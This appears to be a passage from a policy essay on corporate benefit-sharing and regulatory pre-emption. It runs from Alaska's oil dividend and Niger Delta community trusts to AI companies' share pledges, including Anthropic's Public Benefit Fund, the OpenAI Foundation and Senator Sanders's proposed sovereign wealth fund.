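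Recipients and their advocates defend the dividend mainly as household income. Fortune (2025) describes a mother with two sons whose three checks would cover a $2,600 bill with some money left over. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government makes it harder for middle- and lower-income families to cope with rising prices. A $1,000 cut per person would cost a family of four $4,000, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but only 2 percent of a $200,000 income. An income tax could raise the same money while taking less from the poorer family.

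*Owning It* would lead us to expect this. The dividend gives each Alaskan a share of a definite size, and people notice when the state cuts it. This gives them a reason to follow the budget even though they pay no state income tax. But the public debate is largely about how the state divides the money, and people can follow it closely without learning anything about oil pipelines.

The dividend gives residents very little financial stake in how any one oil field operates. Suppose a new field pays the state $100 million in royalties and $25 million of that goes into the fund. If the fund earns 5 percent and the legislature pays all of it out as dividends, each of 600,000 recipients gets about $2 a year. That is too little to make anyone overlook a leak or look for one.

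There seems to be no good evidence that the dividend has changed how closely Alaskans watch the oil industry. The citizens' council in Prince William Sound resulted from the Exxon Valdez spill, which happened seven years after the state began paying the dividend. This doesn't rule out some effect, since nobody can observe an Alaska that had the oil without the dividend. Because the amount has swung since 2016, researchers could run a rough test by checking whether public comments on drilling plans and pipeline permits rise and fall with the payment.

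## How voluntary giving can head off regulation

Alaska already regulated its oil companies when its residents began receiving their dividend. A company can also make an offer before a rule exists, which may persuade people that the rule isn't worth fighting for. Here, pre-emption means a voluntary concession that makes binding regulation less likely, not the displacement of state law by federal law. It doesn't require anyone to sign a promise of silence.

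### When campaigning stops being worth the effort

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) applied a standard idea from the economics of competition to politics. An established firm can keep rivals out of its market by making entry unprofitable. In their model, citizens are the potential entrants, and they must spend time and money to win a new rule. A company can deter them from campaigning by voluntarily giving them part of what they would have campaigned for.

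Suppose a pollution rule would be worth $80 million to a region's residents, and campaigning for it would cost them $30 million and succeed half the time. The expected benefit of campaigning is $40 million, or $10 million after its cost, so they campaign. If the company first makes voluntary pollution cuts worth $25 million to them, the rule would add only $55 million. The expected benefit of campaigning falls to $27.5 million, which is less than its cost, so they don't campaign.

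Cash has a different effect. If residents keep a $25 million payment whatever they do, the rule is still worth another $80 million to them, so they campaign. If campaigning means losing the payment, they are better off taking the money. Shares fall between these two kinds of payment, because residents keep them during a campaign but lose some of their value if the campaign succeeds and the rule cuts profits. The table assumes the rule would reduce the value of $25 million in shares by $10 million.

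| Company's offer | Residents' gain if they stay home | Expected gain if they campaign | Do they campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10 million | Yes |
| Pollution cut worth $25 million | $25 million | $22.5 million | No |
| $25 million in cash, no conditions | $25 million | $35 million | Yes |
| $25 million in cash, lost by campaigning | $25 million | $10 million | No |
| $25 million in shares | $25 million | $30 million | Yes |

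The shares make the campaign less attractive but don't stop it. Residents would drop it only if they expected the rule to reduce the value of their shares by at least $20 million. A $25 million stake would have to lose four-fifths of its value, but a $200 million stake only a tenth. A public shareholding therefore probably has to be large to deter a campaign.

A payment that residents would forfeit by campaigning is also the cheapest way to stop the campaign. It needs to be only slightly more than the $10 million they expect from campaigning, whereas a voluntary pollution cut has to be worth at least $20 million to them. The payment leaves residents barely better off than the campaign would have, and it does not reduce the pollution.

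Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on factories' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. This supports the idea that companies respond to political pressure, though conservation-minded customers and employees may also have pushed them to make the cuts. The finding is weaker evidence that the cuts prevented any particular rule.

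### Who gains when nobody campaigns

Pre-emption can be good for citizens by their own standards. In the example, residents who accept the pollution cut get $25 million for certain, compared with an expected $10 million from campaigning. They avoid the cost of a campaign and the risk of losing it. The company may be better off too. If the rule would cost it $100 million, its expected loss from a campaign is $50 million, so it gains by spending $25 million to avoid one.

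This argument depends on residents knowing what the rule is worth. Suppose they know about the plant's smoke but not that it is also leaking solvent into the groundwater, which the rule would stop too. The rule's true value is $200 million. With no offer from the company, they would campaign because of the smoke and gain $70 million on average. With the voluntary cut, they don't campaign and get $25 million. Their decision is sensible given what they know, but it leaves them $45 million worse off on average.

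It also depends on who bears the harm. If the rule would be worth another $100 million to downstream villages that are too poor to campaign, those villages lose an expected $50 million when the region's residents settle for cleaner air at home, while the residents gain $15 million. Most benefit-sharing deals go to people near the project, so this is a serious problem when the harm spreads beyond them.

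*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model that includes boycotts, also accounts for timing. When companies can regulate themselves, society saves the administrative cost of writing and enforcing rules, but regulation comes later. The delay matters little for a nuisance that stops once the rule is in place, but much more for mine waste that stays on a riverbed for fifty years.

Voluntary action can also invite regulation. Dana and Nadler (2019) point out in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that a company may adopt costly standards in the hope that the government will impose them on its rivals. A regulator that sees a company meet a high standard may also conclude that it can demand more.

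### What happens to support for a rule

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested by experiment whether voluntary measures reduce demand for regulation. The experiments involved American voters, activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon, and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. Participants considered issues such as a ban on plastic food packaging, with or without a voluntary program by companies. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

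Later experiments with the public have found smaller effects. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 people in total, chosen to resemble the US population. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on bottle-deposit laws. Reading about the pledges improved people's opinion of the company, but it had no significant effect on support for the laws and did not make Coca-Cola more persuasive when it took a side.

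In their second study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They told people about Walmart's efforts to reduce insecticides that harm bees, an obscure issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. People who had read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a rule. They were also less likely to expect Walmart to fight a rule, which was associated with more support. The two effects roughly offset each other.

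When Kim and colleagues repeated the original test, in which a whole industry acts, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed an attention check, support fell by less than 2 points.

Dana and Nadler found that announcements of new company practices can raise support for a law requiring them, depending on people's political orientation. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports the opposite effect, from a survey of 1,564 people in Switzerland before a national referendum on Swiss companies' conduct in other countries. About 60 percent favored state intervention at the outset. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but substantially only when the initiatives were credible.

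The evidence suggests that voluntary efforts can reduce public demand for regulation, though this is uncommon and requires a credible effort by a whole industry on an issue people haven't thought much about. A single company's pledge will rarely be enough. But the model concerns people who organize campaigns, whereas these follow-up experiments surveyed the general public. A few hundred activists and officials often decide whether a rule gets written, so the original finding about them matters more than the disappointing replication among ordinary voters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether voluntary efforts help companies lobby regulators or lead activists to pressure companies instead of governments.

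Exposing a hollow promise doesn't necessarily restore demand for regulation. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) gave 2,112 Swiss adults one of three texts: a neutral one, one about an industry's voluntary efforts on plastic waste or car emissions, or that same text followed by an accusation that the efforts were greenwashing. The accusation made people think the efforts were less effective but changed their views on regulation only modestly. In the example of the leaking solvent, residents who learned the truth might lose faith in the company without starting a campaign.

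There is some evidence on shares too. Shortly before a 2023 Swiss referendum on a climate law, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, asked 2,051 people to invest 1,000 francs in one of two real funds, with ten participants chosen at random to receive the proceeds a year later. When the researchers labeled one fund as climate-friendly, 76 percent chose it, compared with 30 percent when they didn't. Everyone could then donate to either side of the referendum. Those who had seen the label gave the campaign for the law an average of 35.1 francs, net of gifts to its opponents, and the others gave 31.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), adds a British replication with similar results.

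The experiment shows that people who invest in a good cause don't feel excused from supporting a law. It doesn't test the financial conflict in the table, because participants had no shares in a polluter whose profits the law would cut. Heeb and colleagues cite a study by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo that comes closer to testing it. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen voters financial assets to trade, and those voters shifted toward parties that favored the peace process. So owning assets can change votes, although Jha and Shayo attributed the shift to what people learned about the economic risks of conflict rather than to a direct interest in their holdings.

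### Gifts to charities and the people who write rules

A company can also direct its giving toward the people who make or comment on rules. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, used tax returns to trace donations by the charitable foundations of large American corporations. They then identified the members of Congress who mattered most to each company by comparing the issues it lobbied on with the members' committee assignments.

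Committee seats change hands, so the study could follow the same company and district over time. When a member joined committees that handled more of a company's issues, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. Contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), which gives openly to candidates, rose too. When a member left Congress, both kinds of giving to the district fell and later recovered. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar charity without one.

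Most corporate giving still seems to have nothing to do with politics. A 10 percent increase in the number of shared issues went with about 6.4 percent more PAC money but only 0.4 percent more charity. If all PAC money is political, the ratio implies that about 6.3 percent of corporate charity is political as well. That is about $1.13 billion of the $18 billion that corporations gave in 2014, and 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year. The estimate assumes that a committee seat raises the value of both kinds of gift to the same degree. If the seat raises the value of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6 percent.

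The researchers did not measure what the companies got in return. But voters can look up a PAC contribution, whereas few would connect a grant to a local housing charity with a bill in committee. If the politician publicizes the grant, voters may think better of both the politician and the company.

A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), examines who comments when federal agencies propose rules. An agency must publish a draft, accept comments and consider them. Officials expect companies to argue for their own interests, and they rely partly on nonprofits to counter those arguments. The study found that between 2003 and 2016, a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money the year before. The grantee's comments were also closer in content to the company's than were other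 nonprofits' comments or its own comments at other times. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comments.

Some donations look like purchases of support. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, it described the evidence as unclear. Electric utilities funded local chapters of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and then asked them to support energy rules that favored fossil fuels. The NAACP's national office published a report denouncing the practice.

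Bertrand and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, that companies give to groups that already agree with them and the money only helps those groups afford to write comments. The timing makes this less likely, because a company would have to spot each group's agreement just as a rule came up. Even if the explanation is right, an official who doesn't know about the grant will think the group is independent of the company. Disclosing the grant with the comment would fix much of the problem with almost no effort.

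### The Niger Delta

Companies sometimes pay for public services that a government has failed to provide. For decades, Shell and Chevron have paid for roads, clinics, schools and water supplies in Nigeria's oil-producing delta. The constitution returns at least 13 percent of oil revenue to the producing states, but much of it never reached the villages beside the wells. Villagers who wanted a clinic often got better results by occupying a company's flow station than by petitioning the state government.

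At first, the companies made separate deals with the villages whose land they operated on, which set those villages against neighbors who got nothing. Chevron changed its approach after ethnic violence around the city of Warri shut down much of its production in 2003. In 2005 it began signing agreements with groups of communities, which it called Global Memorandums of Understanding. The company committed several years of funding, and committees of residents chose and managed the projects. Shell adopted a similar model in 2006, and by the end of 2012 it had agreements with 33 groups covering 349 communities.

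The Consensus Building Institute, an American nonprofit that helped evaluate Chevron's agreements, credited them in a 2012 report with reducing conflict and giving residents real control over development projects. That is plausible, and it fits the evidence from Bolivia that companies do better by negotiating with organizations that represent everyone. But Chevron supported the institute's work on the evaluation. In a 2018 article on Shell's agreements, Egbon, Idemudia and Amaeshi concluded that the power imbalance between the company and the communities limited how far the agreements could make Shell answer to residents. A committee could decide where to put a school but had no say over when Shell replaced a corroding pipeline.

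The UN Environment Programme's *Environmental Assessment of Ogoniland* (2011) documents pollution that the spending on schools and clinics had not addressed. Shell had stopped producing oil in Ogoniland, a part of the delta, in 1993 after mass protests, but its pipelines still crossed the area. The UN team examined more than 200 locations. In one community, families were drinking from wells that contained benzene, which causes cancer, at more than 900 times the World Health Organization's guideline. Of 15 sites that Shell's records listed as cleaned up, 10 still had pollution above the company's own limits.

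The team also reported that Nigeria's national oil spill agency had no means of detecting spills itself and depended on the oil companies for transport to inspect them. The petroleum department, which also enforced environmental rules, belonged to a ministry whose job was to increase production and revenue. The old Minerals Management Service in the United States had the same conflict.

The community agreements did not cause all of this. The pollution and the weak regulators came first, and the companies spent money on clinics partly because the government wasn't doing so. Nobody can say whether Nigeria would have built a better spill agency if Shell and Chevron had paid for less. It is clearer that decades of company spending did not produce inspectors who could visit a pipeline without asking the company for a boat. A UN assessment and a lawsuit in the English courts, both outside the agreements,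 did put pressure on Shell. Shell's Nigerian company paid for the assessment but did not control it. In the lawsuit, the fishing community of Bodo sued over two large spills that happened in 2008 and won a £55 million settlement in 2015.

### Nigeria's host community trusts

Nigeria's Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 made the voluntary model a legal duty. Oil companies must set up a trust for the communities that host their operations and pay 3 percent of their previous year's operating costs into it. 75 percent of the money goes to development projects, 20 percent to a reserve fund and up to 5 percent to administration. The regulator can revoke the license of a company that doesn't comply.

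This is an improvement in some ways. A company can't end the payments when its budget tightens, and the duty to pay comes with the license, so it passes to whoever buys the oil field. That mattered in 2025, when Shell sold its onshore business in Nigeria to a group of mostly local companies.

But the company appoints the trustees, after consulting the communities, and they don't have to come from the area. Under the Act, if vandalism, sabotage or "other civil unrest" damages oil facilities or disrupts production, the community also forfeits its share up to the cost of repairs. If the community above were entitled to all $15 million and repairs cost $2 million, it would receive $13 million.

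This resembles the forfeitable cash in the model, with some differences. Repair costs cap the penalty, so a peaceful march should cost nothing. A blockade is riskier, because the Act does not define civil unrest narrowly. The penalty also falls on all residents, including those who had no part in the damage and could not have stopped an armed gang from tapping a pipeline at night.

It also makes the delta's long-running dispute over whether a given spill came from corrosion or sabotage matter more, because a finding of sabotage now reduces both the company's bill and the community's income. The company knows more about the pipe than anyone else, and the UN team found that inspectors relied on companies even to reach the site. A community therefore needs an independent investigator more than it did before the Act, but the Act doesn't pay for one.

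### When voluntary deals become law

Voluntary arrangements have led to legal ones in Nigeria and elsewhere. Nigeria's government joined the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative voluntarily, and in 2007 Nigeria became the first country to write the scheme into law, making it an offense for companies to submit false figures. In Papua New Guinea in the late 1980s, as the conflict at Panguna worsened, the national government, the province and landowners held a forum to negotiate over the planned Porgera gold mine, although no law required it. The Mining Act of 1992 made such a forum compulsory before the government could approve a large mine. In Alaska, the contract for the citizens' council in Prince William Sound came months before Congress required such a council.

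A voluntary deal can make a law easier to pass because it shows that the idea works and because the companies already doing it have less to lose. These companies may want the law so that competitors have to pay too. This is consistent with the Walmart experiment, in which people took a company's voluntary efforts as a sign that it would not fight a rule.

But in these cases, the pressure continued after the parties signed. Congress was already writing an oil spill law when Alyeska made its contract, and the delta's communities kept protesting, suing and lobbying through the years of voluntary agreements. They wanted a much larger contribution than 3 percent, and the House of Representatives had voted for 5. If residents had given up protesting, suing and lobbying in exchange for the company's money, the government would have had less reason to act.

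A law that copies a voluntary deal can also copy its weaknesses. The Nigerian agreements gave communities a say over clinics and roads but not pipelines, and the trusts that followed have the same limit.

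## What AI companies have offered the public

Oil companies in Nigeria paid communities voluntarily for years before a law required them to. AI companies are now at the voluntary stage. The United States does not require them to share their wealth with the public except through taxes. Most of what they have offered is shares, or plans for shares, in companies that investors value very highly.

### The Windfall Clause

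Before the current offers, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. The share would depend on the size of those profits relative to the world economy, so the promise would cost companies almost nothing unless AI transformed the economy. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

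If world output is $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion a year. A company earning $200 billion would owe 1 percent of the $80 billion above the threshold, or $800 million. A company earning $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign to win goodwill, please their employees and reduce the risk of harsher treatment by governments. The last of these is also the motive for pre-emption. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a contract. The offers companies have made depend on share prices instead of profits, and leave much more to the companies' discretion.

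### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, eight days before it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (Anthropic 2026, *Investing in the public benefit*). Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic gave the effect of AI on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

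The commitment was subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic said in its filing that it had already completed the transfer, contributing 846,840,960 shares, or 5 percent of the total at the end of June, counting stock options and similar claims. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the filing and finds no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing, though Anthropic may still have held one.

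The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. It holds shares in Anthropic, but the public owns nothing until the fund gives something away. Accountants don't count the shares as outstanding while the fund holds them. At Ok Tedi, by contrast, BHP gave its shares to a separate company that it did not own.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between different forms of giving. An ordinary charity could not make some of the payments to individuals that the fund might want to make. But *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that a private foundation has to distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment's value a year, whereas an LLC can distribute nothing and disclose less. For a $70 billion endowment, that minimum would be $3.5 billion. Anthropic still has a financial reason to pass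 the shares on eventually, since it can't claim a tax deduction until they reach a public charity.

Anthropic promised to publish the fund's structure and governance "in the coming months". Until it approves a governance structure, the board decides who receives money and may donate, transfer or sell the shares. Anthropic has not said how much the fund will pay out each year, whether anyone outside the company will help choose the recipients, or what the fund will disclose. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future".

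Anthropic also promised that nobody would use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. Token Runner notes that the filing does not repeat this promise. The promise covers only the fund's shares, so Anthropic can still spend its other money on politics.

These questions remained open after Anthropic's stock market listing in November. On November 22, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still reported that Anthropic planned to dedicate the 5 percent, and the company does not appear to have published the fund's rules since.

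Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good, a figure that combines the fund with other pledges. The seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Pollard values the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which is about 7.5 percent of a $1.5 trillion company. If the fund supplies 5 percent, the remaining 7.5 percent or so must come from employees' pledges and the company's match. The founders and employees choose their own causes, so most of the 20 percent will not pass through the fund.

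### Who votes the shares

The fund holds Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these carry the same claim on profits as ordinary Class A shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. They generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated party acquires them. A charity that received some of the fund's shares could therefore probably vote them, but its votes would have little influence.

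At Anthropic, a single share held by the co-founders' LLC carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that this vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and that the founders can win all three by themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four directors. Existing trustees appoint new trustees.

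The founders and the trustees choose the board that decides what the fund gives away. The trust may make the board more attentive to the public than an ordinary company's board would be, but the public cannot choose or remove the trustees.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A worker who lost a job to AI but owned no shares could not sue the directors for ignoring the people their products affect.

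### What 5 percent comes to per person

At the listing, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the fund's 5 percent would be worth $75 billion. Dividing that among 342 million US residents would give each a one-time payment of about $220. If the fund instead kept its capital and paid out 4 percent a year, it would distribute $3 billion, or about $9 per resident each year. Alaska's dividend has never been that small. If the fund served everyone in the world, in keeping with Anthropic's stated purpose of benefiting humanity, the one-time payment would be about $9 and the annual payment about 37 cents.

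These figures slightly overstate the fund's value on the first day. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 (Anthropic 2026), so the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth $70.3 billion. Anthropic's sale of new shares to investors had diluted the fund's stake to somewhat less than 5 percent. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, which Zinner gives, the holding was worth $75.3 billion.

Spreading the money evenly is one option, and perhaps not the most likely. If the fund paid $3 billion a year to 300,000 people who had lost their jobs, each would receive $10,000. But Anthropic hasn't promised anything to any group, so nobody can plan on receiving it.

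Until Anthropic pays dividends, the fund would have to raise most of the cash for its payouts by selling shares, so a payout of 4 percent a year would use up about 4 percent of them each year. The share price would have to rise by roughly the same percentage for the fund to keep its value. Giving shares away costs Anthropic no cash. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company once the fund's shares reach someone else.

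### How far the extra shares could go

Under the announcement's rule, the fund could gain 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". This could mean that each increase builds on the last, so a baseline price of $83 would give milestones of $124.50, $186.75, $280.13 and so on. It could also mean that each step equals half of the original baseline, giving milestones of $124.50, $166, $207.50 and so on. The second reading is far more generous to the fund once the price has risen a long way.

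The filing confirmed the first reading. Token Runner quotes the passage, which sets each milestone 50 percent above the previous one, starting from the offer price. The shares must also have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before Anthropic issues the new shares must be above it too.

Each step can add new shares equal to 2 percent of the existing total. This increases the number of shares in the company as well as the number in the fund, so the fund's proportion rises by a little less than 2 percentage points. If the fund starts with 5 percent, then after *n* steps it owns

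1 − 0.95 / 1.02ⁿ

of the company. The table shows the most the fund could own under each reading, if the board added the maximum at every step and Anthropic issued no other new shares.

| Share price | Each milestone builds on the last (the actual rule) | Each step is half the original price |
|---|---|---|
| $124.50 (1.5 times the offer price) | 1 step, 6.9% | 1 step, 6.9% |
| $166 (2 times) | 1 step, 6.9% | 2 steps, 8.7% |
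| $249 (3 times) | 2 steps, 8.7% | 4 steps, 12.2% |
| $415 (5 times) | 3 steps, 10.5% | 8 steps, 18.9% |
| $830 (10 times) | 5 steps, 14.0% | 18 steps, 33.5% |

At ten times the offer price, Anthropic would be worth about $15 trillion, and a 14 percent stake would be worth $2.1 trillion. That is about $6,100 per US resident, or $245 a year at a 4 percent payout. Most of the increase comes from the higher share price. Without the extra shares, the fund would still own 5 percent, worth $750 billion, or about $2,200 per resident.

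Anthropic's board may add less than 2 percent at any step, or nothing. It would decide on each addition after the shares had become very valuable, and other shareholders would bear the cost. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, a company would owe more as its profits grew, whether or not its directors still supported the idea.

### OpenAI's proposal and the reported talks

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in economic growth driven by AI. The fund could hold a range of assets and pay the returns directly to people. The proposal was a recommendation to policymakers about the economy as a whole, and OpenAI did not commit any of its own shares.

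On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had held early talks about giving the US government a stake. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the preliminary idea was for each leading American AI company to put 5 percent of its shares into one government vehicle, which might resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund. It was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported the idea, and a deal this large would probably need an act of Congress.

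At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per US resident. An annual payout of 4 percent of that value would give each resident about $5. If Anthropic had joined on the same terms, the two stakes together would have paid each resident about $14 a year.

The reports omit the terms that matter most for oversight, including whether the government's shares would carry votes and who would manage them. They also don't describe anything the government would give in return, but the talks took place while it was making decisions about the companies' products. NBC Palm Springs reports that the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and that export controls had held up Anthropic's Claude models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) adds that the companies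 faced scrutiny in Washington over whether Americans would benefit from their high valuations.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, already holds a much larger stake than the one in the reported talks. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the Foundation and received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

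A 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion at the March valuation, or about $650 per US resident, although later share sales may have reduced the percentage. The Foundation said it would put $25 billion into health research and into making society more resilient to AI. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report a $1 billion commitment this year to build up its grantmaking, less than half a percent of the $220 billion.

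The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it has the control that Anthropic's fund lacks. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they would be overseeing decisions they had helped make. The Foundation's safety committee is better placed to check the company because it can halt the release of a model.

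This arrangement also differs from the other offers because outside officials negotiated it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring. They agreed not to after OpenAI made commitments about safety and governance, including the safety committee's authority, which the two officials can enforce. The Foundation's 26 percent is therefore better understood as a settlement over assets that already belonged to a charity than as a gift.

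### Senator Sanders's bill and President Trump's statements

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law requiring AI companies to hand over shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, whose text Sanders released on June 18. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the federal government a 50 percent share of the leading companies. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business, and only that part would be taxed.

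A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Sanders wants the fund's voting shares to let the public "stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments. The fund could not sell its shares or bail out an AI company. Each year, Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average market value on payments to the public and on needs such as housing, education and health care.

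Sanders estimated the first annual payments at about $1,000 per person, which would cost $342 billion a year. Covering that with 5 percent of the fund each year would require a fund worth $6.8 trillion, and the AI businesses it half owned would have to be worth $13.7 trillion. At the values above, Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $2.35 trillion. A half stake in the two companies would support payments of about $170 per person, so Sanders's estimate depends on including many other companies, such as the AI businesses of the large technology firms.

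The money would also have to come from dividends. For the fund to receive 5 percent of the value of its Anthropic shares, Anthropic would have to pay all its shareholders $75 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

If the fund owned half of Anthropic's Class A shares while the founders kept their special share, the fund would cast about 25 percent of the general vote and could not elect any director on its own. To give the public the power Sanders describes, the law would have to override the company's voting structure as well as transfer its stock.

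The bill would also face a constitutional challenge. Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population, which would be unworkable for a tax on companies concentrated in California. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court left open whether this rule applies to a tax on what people own. Supporters could describe the bill as a tax on doing business, which doesn't have to be divided this way. Companies could also argue that the government was taking their shareholders' property without paying for it. These arguments may never reach a court, because the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call.

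President Trump has supported public stakes in more general terms. In June he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss the idea and described an arrangement "where the American public essentially becomes a partner". He gave no percentage and did not say whether people would receive money or the government would hold the shares.

His administration's investment in the chipmaker Intel gives some idea of what it might accept. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in an AI company would give the government a financial interest in the company's success but hardly any say as an owner.

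### Deals over data centers

People who live near AI data centers are more like residents of a mining town. The projects use land, power and sometimes a great deal of water in one place, and they often need some form of local government approval before construction can begin.

In September 2025, Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a large data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a type of land use. The township settled in October. OpenAI and Oracle then announced the site as part of Stargate, their program to build data centers.

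Under the settlement, the developer agreed to pay about $14 million toward fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. The payments are small, about 0.2 percent of the project's value, which its backers put at more than $7 billion. The developer also agreed to limit noise and use a cooling system that recirculates its water. In return, the township gave up its power to refuse the project. The township can ask the court to enforce the terms because the agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order.

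Residents had less power over the electricity supply. The utility, DTE, asked state regulators to approve its contracts for the site without a contested hearing, in which outside parties could have questioned witnesses and demanded evidence. Unlike the limits on noise, the contracts were not fully public, and extensive redactions hid some terms that might affect residents' electricity bills. The regulators approved the contracts with conditions in December 2025, over the objections of people who wanted a hearing.

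County officials in Tucson, Arizona, signed a nondisclosure agreement in 2024 about a data center called Project Blue. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the land and rezone it, though the county had not publicly named the company that would use the site. The news outlet Arizona Luminaria then used county records to identify the company as Amazon Web Services.

The developer also wanted Tucson to annex the land so that it could use the city's water system. It offered to pay for a pipeline carrying reclaimed water, and the project would have brought tax revenue. After crowded public meetings, the city council unanimously rejected annexation in August. The developer went ahead with the project outside the city, using a design that needed far less water for cooling, and state regulators later approved the project's power supply.

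The council's refusal did not stop the data center, but it probably changed the design. It also left the city with no contract with the developer and no conditions of its own to enforce. Residents could still object, which a non-opposition clause would have prevented, but a nondisclosure agreement kept them from learning whom they were dealing with until the county had voted.

Some companies have also made promises that apply to all their sites. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would cover the increases its data centers cause in consumers' electricity prices, including the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect them. This might be worth more to a household than the fund's $9 a year. But consumers have no contract with Anthropic, and it is difficult to work out how much of a price increase one data center caused. The promise would be easier to enforce if state regulators wrote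 it into the rates utilities charge the data centers.

### The share offers compared

The table covers the arrangements that involve shares. The first two exist, while the others are proposals.

| | Anthropic's fund | OpenAI Foundation | Reported 5 percent plan | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the shares? | A subsidiary that Anthropic owns | A nonprofit | A government vehicle | A federal fund |
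| Who votes them? | Nobody, while the fund holds them | The Foundation, which also appoints the company's directors | Not reported | The fund, under a board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
| Who picks the recipients? | Anthropic's board, until it approves other rules | The Foundation's board | Not reported, though residents might receive dividends | Congress, through annual spending |
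| What do the companies get in return? | Nothing stated | The two attorneys general did not oppose OpenAI's restructuring | Nothing reported | Nothing, because the transfer is a tax |
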